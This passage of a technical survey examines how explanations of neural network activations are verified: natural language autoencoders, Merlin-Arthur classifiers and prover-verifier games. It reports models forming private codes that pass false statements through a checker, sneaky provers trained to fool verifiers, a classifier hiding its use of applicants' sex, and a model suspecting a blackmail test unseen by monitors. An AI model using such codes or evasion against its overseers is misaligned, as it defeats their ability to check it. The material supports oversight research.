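Chen also proves a limit on the accuracy of such rules. Let D be the largest difference between active and inactive examples in the probability of any pattern of marks. A rule that uses only the marks then has a balanced accuracy of at most (1 + D)/2. Suppose the middle token has a mark in 97 percent of active examples and 1 percent of inactive ones. D is then at least 0.96, and a rule can score 0.98. If the marks follow the same distribution in both kinds of example, D is 0 and every such rule scores 0.5. Chen worked out how to construct fuzzing items with this property but did not build them.

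For simulation, Chen avoided the position shortcut by building a test set from ordinary text cut at random places, and the last row of the table shows the results. When Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features, the scorer's correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013, so the scorer does use the description. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence only if it beats every rule that ignores the description and collapses when the descriptions are shuffled. This is a sensible minimum, but a description of some other feature is about the easiest false description to reject. A sound checker would also have to reject descriptions that are nearly right and ones that a prover has optimised against the scorer.

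### Scores that change from run to run

Scores can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to the feature. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored roughly 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. At 1, every feature gets the same score each time. Near 0, a feature's score in one run gives no information about its score in the next. (The estimate can fall slightly below 0 by chance.) The results for Pythia-160M were:

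| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Collection the texts came from | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Redrawing the examples accounted for 59 percent of the variance in simulation scores, while the design of the sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7 percent, even though researchers often use these scores to compare designs. This instability is hard to see in the averages, because the mean simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four collections of text. But the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

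Some of the variation between collections may be real, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But that can't explain why scores also varied between two collections of general web text, or between two draws from the same collection.

For a checker with a threshold, this noise lowers completeness, because a good description can fail on an unlucky draw of examples. It also makes retries more useful to a prover, who can redraw the examples until a bad description passes. The prover may also choose which features to describe. In fuzzing, rewording a description can change its score too, so a prover can try many phrasings of the same false claim. Averaging over more examples would reduce the noise but wouldn't remove a shortcut in the data.

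### Turning an activation into text and back

Natural language autoencoders compare a description with the activation itself, so nobody has to choose test texts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained them on several of Anthropic's Claude models. The verbaliser, which writes the description, is a copy of the model under study and receives the activation in place of a word. The reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the description, is a copy of the model's lower layers. Both learn to reduce the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations.

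The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared distance divided by the variance of the real activations. A reconstructor that output the average activation for every description would score 0, and one that rebuilt every activation perfectly would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In proof terms, the verbaliser is the prover and the reconstructor is the checker, but training rewards them for agreeing with each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the objective requires a description to be readable, or even related to the activation's content. The descriptions are readable because both models are first trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and a penalty then discourages the verbaliser from departing from normal text. In some early experiments without this preparation, the text became gibberish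 while the score kept rising.

A simple model shows why false statements survive this kind of training. Suppose a story's main character is equally likely to be a man or a woman, and the character's sex shifts one part of the activation up or down by a. If the description omits the character's sex, the reconstructor's best guess for this part is the midpoint, with a squared error of a². If the description gives the sex and is right with probability p, the best guess is a shift of (2p − 1)a in the stated direction, with an average squared error of a²(1 − (2p − 1)²).

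At p = 0.6, the error is 0.96a², so a confident guess that is wrong 40 percent of the time scores slightly better than saying nothing. The error is 0.36a² at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, because the reconstructor learns to reverse a statement that is nearly always wrong. The objective rewards statements for the information they carry, which is the same whether they are reliably true or reliably false.

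### Identifying an activation without describing it

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev independently developed a closely related method and tested it on the model Qwen3-8B. The test turned each of 1,000 activations into a description, turned the description back into an activation, and checked which of the 1,000 originals was nearest to the result. The nearest was the activation that had been described 95.7 percent of the time.

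Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. The topic, the grammar and a rough idea of the preceding words may well supply that much, so this result may not be strong evidence for the descriptions. Chalnev regards it mostly as confirmation that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good. In one example, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description was about Sarah giving away marbles.

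The descriptions also omit information that the activations contain. Chalnev took activations from just before the model answered simple sums. For 50 sums with two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the right answer, but a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted directly to the activations, recovered the first digit every time. Probes also beat the descriptions on all six classification tasks Chalnev tried. For example, a probe identified the gender of a biography's subject from the last token 81 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a language model reading the description.

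Šekrst and Geld argue that rebuilding an activation from a description tests only whether the description has enough information to identify the activation, not whether the description is true. The experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* shows this difference, since true descriptions always beat descriptions of other activations but often lost to similar descriptions with false details. True descriptions beat rivals with a single false claim about 60 percent of the time, but this rate comes from only 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it may be no better than chance.

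The test was also fairly easy. The reader was the autoencoder's own reconstructor, which could compare its result with the real activation, something a human monitor never sees. The false claims were about the conversation the model was reading, so anyone could have caught them by checking the transcript. The experiment did not cover claims about the model's plans or intentions, which an overseer would most want to verify.

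### Checking one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited individual claims in descriptions written by a publicly released autoencoder for the model Qwen-2.5-7B. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims to a contrary one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and measured how far the score dropped. The drop exceeded 0.05 for only 2.1 percent of the claims. It exceeded 0.02 for 4.2 percent and 0.10 for 1.6 percent.

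For the other claims, a prover could state the opposite with almost no loss in score. The 2 percent figure is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. If it missed specific claims at a similar rate, the true share would still be under 10 percent.

The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject of the text. Many of the specifics may not be in the activation. A linear probe recovered specific facts only about 6 percent of the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18 percent for the gist. The verbaliser apparently fills in the missing details with plausible ones.

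Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found much the same in their audit of an autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6. A smaller model extracted the claims that anyone could check against the text and judged whether they were true. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly flat during training while the score improved. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, a description might give the subject correctly but name a chronicle that the text never mentions.

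They also tried to check single claims by deleting each one and measuring how much worse the reconstructor's output became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but the results were noisy for individual texts, and they call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims. A better sign that a claim was true was its recurrence in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

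### Private codes

Some false statements in a description do affect the score. Dingeto trained autoencoders on stories and marketplace scenes made from templates, where the truth of every statement is known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed what Dingeto calls private codes, in which reconstruction depends on false wording. The share of statements that reconstruction depended on was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share that were true.

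To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto gave the same texts to a second reconstructor that had been trained separately. It still relied on the true statements, but in the parts of the text that carried codes, the share of statements it depended on was only 0.08 to 0.23, compared with 0.53 to 0.89 for the first reconstructor. One code used a detail that the model had not yet processed when it produced the activation, so the statement could not have described the activation's content.

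Soundness requires the meaning of a claim to be fixed before the prover and verifier interact. In the three-colouring protocol, "this graph has a valid colouring" means the same thing whoever checks it. But a reconstructor trained together with a verbaliser learns what sentences mean from how the verbaliser uses them. Suppose the verbaliser tends to write "the buyer is called Anna" when an item is expensive. The reconstructor then learns to treat this as meaning "the item is expensive" and rebuilds the activation well. If the item is expensive but the buyer has another name, the sentence is false in English, but the checker accepts it because it is true in the code the two models share. Even a proof that the reconstructor never accepts a statement that is false in this code would not protect someone who reads the statement as English.

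It is unclear how much this happens in large models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that when an uninvolved model rewrote a description, the activation rebuilt from it moved only 2.1 percent of the way towards the one rebuilt from another activation's description.

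These results are good evidence against codes that depend on phrasing or word order. They provide little evidence about codes made of false facts, because a faithful translation preserves those facts. For example, the name "Anna" stays the same in French. Dingeto's method can detect such codes by comparing whether a claim is true with how it affects the rebuilding. On Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, the rebuilding depended on 48 percent of the words that the verbaliser claimed were in the text, but only 6 percent of them actually were.

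### What the descriptions are useful for

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, read them for recurring themes and confirm anything important by other means. They don't present a high score as proof that a description is true. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

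They also tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. When Claude was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit theme in the description with a mouse theme, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model switched to rhymes such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the information in the description therefore has a causal effect on the output, although the test covers only the words that changed.

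*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence, from copies of four open models that had been trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalisers had not been trained on these copies. Every copy received the same prompts, which didn't contain the secret word, so the verbalisers can't have guessed it from the prompt. They named a copy's own secret at 12 to 25 percent of positions and another copy's secret at no more than 2.8 percent.

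*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that auditors have used the method on more recent Claude models before release. Bazzani and Mossing also asked Qwen3-8B to judge an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of an old book. For almost every phrasing of these questions, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

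The audits used a search of the training data, an intervention or a known secret word to check the descriptions, rather than the reconstruction score. A tool that suggests leads can be valuable even if many of them are wrong, as long as someone checks them. But treating the absence of a warning as evidence of safety is risky. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion.

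Evidence that confirms a description can also fit another explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned testing more often for test transcripts than for transcripts of real use, and less often once the tests were made more realistic. They conclude that the method can detect when a model believes it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that encoded only how artificial the prompt looks would give the same results.

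A higher reconstruction score does not reliably indicate a more useful description. Bazzani and Mossing tracked performance on several tests during training, and all of the results improved at first. After the first 100 steps, performance declined on the tests about the period of old books and techniques for solving maths problems, while the reconstruction score kept rising. They suggest that the verbaliser was replacing information useful to auditors with details that helped more with reconstruction.

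### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix for private codes is to use a reader that did not train with the verbaliser. In Dingeto's artificial scenarios, switching to a separate reconstructor lowered the score by 0.17 to 0.38. Most of this drop appears to come from the codes, because the second reader still relied on the true statements. The reader could also be a person, with human judgment serving as an oracle.

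Freezing the reader before training the verbaliser restores the usual order in an interactive proof, where the verifier is fixed before the prover chooses a strategy. Freezing doesn't show that the reader is sound. Dingeto simulated a prover that changes a true word in a description to a false one, choosing whichever change gives the best reconstruction score. This prover avoided about 87 percent of the usual penalty for a false description. A frozen reader also goes out of date if the model under study keeps training. In Dingeto's experiments, the performance of frozen linear probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further steps, although a simple realignment restored it.

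Paraphrasing every description before the reader sees it lowers the score very little. It removes codes that depend on phrasing, but not codes made of false facts. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, stronger rewrites, such as removing contradictions or cutting a description to two or three sentences, lowered the score substantially. These rewrites remove genuine information along with anything hidden.

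Rewarding individual claims has had mixed results. Dingeto rewarded a verbaliser for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but an independent audit found no improvement. The verbaliser had mostly merged and repackaged its sentences, which changed the units counted for the reward.

Bazzani and Mossing instead had a language-model judge reward true claims and penalise false ones for the last 50 steps of training. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had planted in the activations. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. This is predictable when only truth is rewarded, because a vague claim such as "the model is processing text" is always true. The judge could also assess only claims that can be checked against the text, not claims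 about the model's reasoning.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests training on comparisons between true descriptions and close rivals. This would at least reward the ability to tell them apart, which oversight requires, but nobody has yet reported how much it would lower the reconstruction score.

Dingeto's preferred repair changes the model being explained. During training, extra linear classifiers predict chosen facts from the model's activations, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to predict. Separate probes, fitted afterwards, then check the verbaliser's claims. In the artificial scenarios, this raised the share of claims about the chosen facts that could be checked from 37 to 100 percent. New verbalisers trained on the modified model developed no private codes.

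The model's next-token predictions get worse as it has to keep more words readable. For 64 chosen words in Pythia-160M, the average probability of the correct next token fell by about 1 percent, which is within the noise. For 512 words, it fell by 13 to 18 percent. A new verbaliser's claims about which words were in the text were true 44 percent of the time, up from 6 percent, so its prose was still unreliable. The probes did much better. When Dingeto's simulated prover added false claims to descriptions without lowering their scores, a probe rated a true claim above a false one 95 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent in the unmodified model. The figure was 91 percent against a prover that also had access to the probe.

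This protection covers only the chosen words; for other words, the modified model was no easier to check than the original. Dingeto's provers could edit the description but not the activations, so the results don't cover a model that has learned to hide information from the probe. Overwriting the chosen content also barely changed the model's behaviour, so a probe can confirm that a fact is present in an activation even when the model hardly uses it.

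## Verifiers trained against a deceptive prover

A prover that writes descriptions and a verifier that reads them can develop a private code because the same reward trains both. Adding a second prover that tries to fool the verifier discourages this, because it can use any such code to mislead the verifier. Researchers have trained verifiers against such opponents for both image classifiers and language models. They usually report how often the opponent fails and call this soundness, although the result covers only the provers they tried.

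### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier with three players, two of them named after the players in Babai's protocol. Arthur, the verifier, has to classify an image from only a few of its pixels. Merlin sees the whole image and picks pixels to lead Arthur to the right class, while Morgana picks pixels to lead him to a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know who picked the pixels, and he may answer "Don't know!". Merlin's pixels are the explanation, and Arthur's answer can depend only on them because he sees nothing else.

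Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can cheat by using features unrelated to the class as a code. Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and sea and sky are equally common in both. Merlin could show a patch of sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur would learn this code and always be right. Morgana can exploit the code by showing Arthur the sky in a picture of a boat, so that he answers "island". Arthur's best response is to abstain when he sees only sea or sky, and Merlin then has to show the boat or the island itself.

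Wäldchen and colleagues also observed cheating in practice, on five classes of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. When they trained Merlin and Arthur without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low even when Merlin's pixels carried little information about the digit. When they added Morgana and kept her success rate below 5 percent, the measured cheating fell to zero, and Arthur made more mistakes when Merlin could show only a few pixels.

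### From error rates to informative features

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the average precision of Merlin's features. If Merlin picks a feature from a random image, the average precision is the probability that another random image containing that feature belongs to the same class. With two equally common classes, a precision of 0.5 means the features are uninformative, and 1 means they determine the class. Precision is hard to measure directly because a feature big enough to identify the class rarely occurs twice in a dataset of complex images.

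The bound depends on four main quantities:

- The completeness error, ε_c, is the share of images for which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's features.
- The soundness error, ε_s, is the share of images for which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class. (For this and the completeness error, the theorem uses the class with the higher share.)
- The relative success rate, α, compares the two provers on images that contain a feature Merlin has used successfully. It is Morgana's rate of convincing Arthur of the wrong class divided by Merlin's rate of convincing him of the right one.
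- The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, is large if some set of features is concentrated in a few images of one class but spread over many images of the other.

The soundness error here belongs to one particular Morgana, and α is meant to correct for her weaknesses. If B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller, the theorem states:

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

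It gives the following guarantees when both errors are 5 percent and the classes are equally common. The last column converts precision into bits of information about the class, where one bit means knowing the class for certain.

| κ | α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 6 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.13 bits |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.19 | none |

In the last row, Morgana is only a tenth as successful as Merlin, and the guarantee is useless because even uninformative features have a precision of 0.5. To guarantee a precision of 0.90 again with these values of κ and α, the measured soundness error would have to fall from 5 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

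An artificial dataset of 14 images shows why κ matters. In the first class, six images each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six different fruits. In the second class, six images each show one of those fruits, and a seventh shows all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This works for 12 of the 14 images, and Morgana can fool Arthur only on the other two, so both errors are one in seven. But each fish appears in exactly one image of each class, so its precision is 0.5. The value of κ is 6, because a given fish appears in every second-class image that contains fish but in only one of the six in the first class. With 99 kinds each of fish and fruit instead of six, both errors would fall to 1 percent and the precision would still be 0.5.

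A low α can hide a failure too. Suppose each image in the first class has exactly 20 bright pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number. Each of these sets of 20 also occurs in an image of the second class, among many other bright pixels. Merlin shows the 20 pixels for the first class and any 21 bright pixels for the second. Arthur checks the sum or counts the pixels, and he is always right. To fool him, Morgana would have to find 20 pixels with the right sum in an image of the second class, which is an NP-hard problem. If no efficient prover can solve it, Arthur is computationally sound even though Merlin's explanations for the first class are uninformative.

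Neither κ nor α is easy to measure on real data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the number of features in a single image. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if features are patches of a fixed size, this limit is several hundred, which is too high for the bound to guarantee anything at error rates of 5 percent. If any set of pixels counts as a feature, the limit is 2⁷⁸⁴. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore assume that κ and 1/α are small.

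Wäldchen and colleagues tested this assumption on two pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, whose images are simple enough for features to recur. For example, 13 images shared one feature that Merlin had picked from a 4, and all 13 were fours. The theorem's bound stayed below the measured precision throughout, as it should if the assumption holds. The bound was tight when Merlin could show many pixels but dropped sharply when he could show only a few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the classes. Two pairs of digits are limited evidence about other data, and the researchers call for more extensive tests.

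### A hiring model with something to hide

A company might want to discriminate without its explanations revealing it. Wäldchen and colleagues simulated this by training Arthur on a census dataset to accept only men. They let Merlin show Arthur one fact about each applicant and penalised Merlin for showing "sex".

Without a soundness requirement, Merlin hid the applicant's sex in a code by showing Arthur the education of men and the working hours of women, so Arthur could still discriminate successfully. Morgana could have reversed his decisions by showing the working hours of a man or the education of a woman. When Arthur had to resist Morgana at least 90 percent of the time, Merlin went back to showing "sex" despite the same penalty. A heavier penalty made him hide it again, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 0.45, close to chance, so the discrimination stopped.

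Ordinary explanation methods did much worse on the same task. Wäldchen and colleagues trained standard classifiers to hide their use of "sex" from six popular methods that rank features by importance. The classifiers identified the applicant's sex more than 98 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a classifier without access to that feature. None of the six methods ranked "sex" highly.

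The original data also contained marital status and relationship, which the main experiment left out because they correlate strongly with sex. When Wäldchen and colleagues put them back, Merlin could avoid showing "sex" and Arthur still discriminated with 71 percent accuracy, mostly by using relationship. This is consistent with the theorem because relationship is informative about sex. The explanation is accurate, but an auditor has to recognise that the company is using relationship as a substitute for sex.

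The auditor would also have to supply their own Morgana, since a company has no reason to build a good one. If the company's Merlin is a better search program than the auditor's Morgana, α is low and the audit may pass a dishonest classifier.

### How hard deceptive features are to find

A dataset may contain sets of features like the fish and fruit that no one can find. In *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, Wäldchen (2023) considers a Merlin and an Arthur who cooperate to use the least informative features they can while keeping both error rates low. He proves that finding the best way to do this is NP-hard.

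The proof starts from the known hard problem of finding a group of k people in a social network with as many friendships among them as possible. For each person, Wäldchen creates an input outside the class. For each friendship, he creates two inputs inside the class, which share two features. One occurs nowhere else, so it is perfectly informative. The other also occurs in the inputs for the two friends, so its precision is 0.5. Merlin wants to use the uninformative features as often as possible, but each one gives Morgana two inputs on which she can fool Arthur. If the soundness requirement limits her to k such inputs, Merlin's best choice is the group of k people with the most friendships among them.

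Under a conjecture about finding dense groups in random networks, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to come within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the best deception either, where m is the number of features. For a million features, that factor is only about 6. The best deception can exceed what the measured error rates suggest by a factor of around m, so a cheating pair that fell short of it by a factor of 6 could still deceive far more than those rates suggest.

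Wäldchen points out that the result is about the worst case. Classification is also NP-hard in the worst case, but neural networks do it well on real data. A developer who helps choose the data may not need to search, because they could plant a deceptive set of features and remember where it is.

### Concepts instead of pixels

Merlin-Arthur classifiers work on handwritten digits but not on large photographs, which have too many pixels to choose from. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by first running each image through a separate network that scores it on a list of concepts, such as "mug" or "metal sphere". Merlin and Morgana then pick concepts for Arthur instead of pixels, 32 for each photograph and 12 for each simpler computer-generated scene.

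| Images | Ordinary network, accuracy | Pixels, completeness / soundness | Concepts, completeness / soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 81.5% | 15.3% / 96.3% | 83.3% / 99.99% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.0% | 35.1% / 99.7% | 67.0% / 99.9% |
| COCOLogic (classes defined by logical rules) | 65.8% | 42.6% / 97.7% | 75.4% / 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (generated scenes) | 98.7% | 97.6% / 99.9% | 97.9% / 100% |

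Completeness is how often Arthur names the right class with Merlin's help, and soundness is how often he avoids a wrong answer when Morgana picks. The pixel version on CIFAR-100 is a reminder that soundness means little without completeness. With concepts, Arthur beats an ordinary network on two of the four datasets. (The ordinary network works from pixels, so some of the gain may come from the concepts rather than the game.)

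The high soundness figures were measured against a Morgana that is a small neural network trained alongside Merlin. It has to learn a general strategy and apply it to new images. In their MNIST experiments, Wäldchen and colleagues also used a Morgana that searches for a misleading selection on each image separately. They note that this search can find weaknesses immediately, while a trained network needs time to adapt. Such a search might well lower some of the figures in the table.

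Turan and colleagues write that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data, and they treat the theory as motivation for their design rather than as something the experiments measure. The concept network is also outside the game. If it gives a high "mug" score to pictures of something else, Merlin can use the score as evidence, Arthur can rely on it, and a person reading the explanation will misunderstand it.

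The guarantee also depends on the data. Turan and colleagues trained models on generated scenes in which irrelevant attributes, such as a cube being grey, always went with certain classes, and tested them on scenes without this pattern. In the three-class version, accuracy dropped by 5.2 percentage points for their model and 3.7 for a comparable model trained without provers. Morgana could not have helped, because a grey cube was good evidence for the class in the training data. When 1 percent of the training scenes broke the pattern, accuracy dropped by 2.3 points for their model and 4.3 for the comparable one.

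### Language models as provers

Prover-verifier games apply the same idea to arguments as well as to parts of an input. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced them in 2021, in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, and tested them on small yes-or-no problems. They showed that a verifier can learn a reliable rule even from a prover that argues for an answer whether or not it is right. Wäldchen and colleagues note that the theory assumes a perfect strategy exists and that training can find it, an assumption that often fails when explanations must be short.

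The order of moves also matters, and in the definition of soundness the verifier moves first. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that when the verifier moves first and the prover may use any strategy, the stable outcomes of the game are exactly those with perfect completeness and soundness. Real language models can't carry out every strategy, and training may not reach a stable outcome, so the theorem describes a goal rather than their system.

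The researchers trained models from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems with known answers. The prover wrote worked solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. It was rewarded for solutions the verifier rated as convincing, but the answer had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. The verifier was a much smaller model trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included solutions from all earlier provers, then trained a new prover against it.

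Kirchner and colleagues define soundness as rejecting every incorrect solution from adversaries "of the same model class" as the helpful prover. They want to know whether one system can trust another of a given size, design and training. Limiting the adversaries resembles computational soundness, but the limit is tied to particular models, so a guarantee for current provers would not automatically cover later ones.

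To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new provers that played only the sneaky role, using three different rewards. Under two of the rewards, an attack succeeded if nearly all its solutions were wrong and they scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. Under the third, which rewarded only convincing the verifier, an attack succeeded if the prover's accuracy fell below 20 percent. After the first round, verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size (in training compute) withstood all three attacks, which ran for 8,000 training steps. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. Because the criteria use averages, even a failed attack may have produced some wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

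Neither very small nor very large verifiers worked well. Training was unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. When the verifier was as big as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would help in both cases. One of the rewards also led to worse training, and they suspect this was because the helpful and sneaky provers had developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the maths.

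In a further test, people had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. Over the rounds, they got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, although the latter result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

These verifiers judge whether an answer is right. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a solution can be easy to check without revealing how the model reached it. Training an explanation checker the same way would require many explanations that researchers already know to be true or false. They have these for small artificial networks, but rarely for language models.

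The games so far consist of a single message. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, extends them to longer exchanges between a weaker verifier and one or more stronger provers, with experiments on comparing graphs and checking code. Unlike the verifier in the classical graph game, a neural network that learns its own questions has no proven error rate, so researchers have to measure its errors.

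### The accuracy lost to legibility

Training a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check makes it less accurate than training it only to be right, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Their prover reached about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only on correctness, according to Kim and Lee (2026), *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. But the second model's solutions were much harder to follow. It solved each problem in several different ways, and by the end of training its text was largely unintelligible.

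Kim and Lee divide the work between a solver, which learns only to get the right answer, and a translator, which rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it. A sneaky translator, which also receives the correct answer, writes arguments for wrong answers. Kim and Lee used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for the solver and translators, and a model about a fifth of that size for the verifier.

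| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The gap between this game and the ordinary one may exaggerate the benefit, since Kim and Lee suggest that the ordinary prover may also have done badly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but didn't test whether people find them easier to check.

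Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the reasoning is completely different. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. But a translation meant to explain the solver could be a tidy argument that the solver never used, and their verifier cannot detect this.

### Verifiers that nobody has to train

The self-proving models that Paradise describes use a hand-designed verifier that is proven sound against every prover. Only the prover learns, so training affects completeness, meaning how often the model can prove its correct answers, but not soundness.

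For example, suppose a model has to find the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, and it answers 53 and supplies the integers 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159, and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The second check shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides 53. If the model answered 106, the first check would fail, since 106 doesn't divide 159. If it answered 1, it would need integers u and v with 212u + 159v = 1, and these don't exist because the left side is always a multiple of 53. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so the soundness error is zero however the model was trained, and even a model that tries to exploit the verifier gets its reward only when its answer is correct.

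Some explanation checkers already have verifiers of this kind. A program by Gross and colleagues derives a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and another checker tests a description on fresh random inputs. A developer could train a model to pass either check without weakening that check's guarantee, as long as the network stays fixed and the inputs for the second check are fresh. A trained Arthur is useful for claims that nobody can write down a rule to check, such as which pixels are evidence of a boat.

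### What a failed attack shows

If an auditor runs Morgana on 10,000 random images and she never fools Arthur, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that this Morgana would fool him on fewer than 0.03 percent of such images. But as with any trained adversary, the result gives only a lower bound on the soundness error, however many images the auditor uses. Here that bound is zero.

The choice of attack can make a large difference. If Kirchner and colleagues had used only one of their three attacks, they might have judged the smaller verifiers safe before round 4. They call their own attacks "far from complete" and know of no simple way to test against every sneaky prover. They note that a decade of work on protecting image classifiers from adversarial inputs has had limited success.

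Failed attacks still help estimate how much effort a successful attack would take. If a sneaky prover needs more training in each round to find a weakness, the verifier is becoming harder to deceive, at least with the methods tried. That may be enough if the real provers have no more computing power or skill than the test attackers, but it provides little assurance if the prover is a more capable model than any the auditor can train.

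In small cases, the auditor can check every choice Morgana has. If Merlin shows one of 12 facts about each job applicant, for example, Morgana has only 12 choices per applicant. Her measured success rate is then the true soundness error, apart from a sampling error of under two percentage points at 99 percent confidence with 10,000 applicants in each class. The auditor doesn't need to assume anything about α, and κ is at most 12. If the completeness and soundness errors were both 1 percent and the classes were equally common, the theorem would guarantee a precision of at least 0.88. But if Merlin picks 32 concepts from a list of 1,000, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible selections, and the auditor has to rely on whatever Morgana they can build.

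## Debate and other protocols for claims that rest on judgment

Many claims about a network depend partly on calculation and partly on judgment. Suppose a prover claims that, in a fixed list of a million documents, a feature is active on the medical texts and no others. A program can compute whether the feature is active on a document from the network's weights and the document's text. But a person has to judge whether the document is a medical text, and nobody can write down the exact rule that the person follows. A single prover can prove the calculation with known methods, but the judgment is much harder to handle.

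### Proving the calculation

A network is an explicit circuit of additions, multiplications and simple functions, so sumcheck-style protocols apply to it. Chen and colleagues, who study proofs with a single AI prover, build on a protocol of this kind by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the depth of the computation, but only very slowly with the total number of operations. They also use a protocol by Kilian, in which the prover commits to a long, specially encoded proof and then reveals the few places that the verifier picks. This protocol requires less work from the verifier but is only computationally sound.

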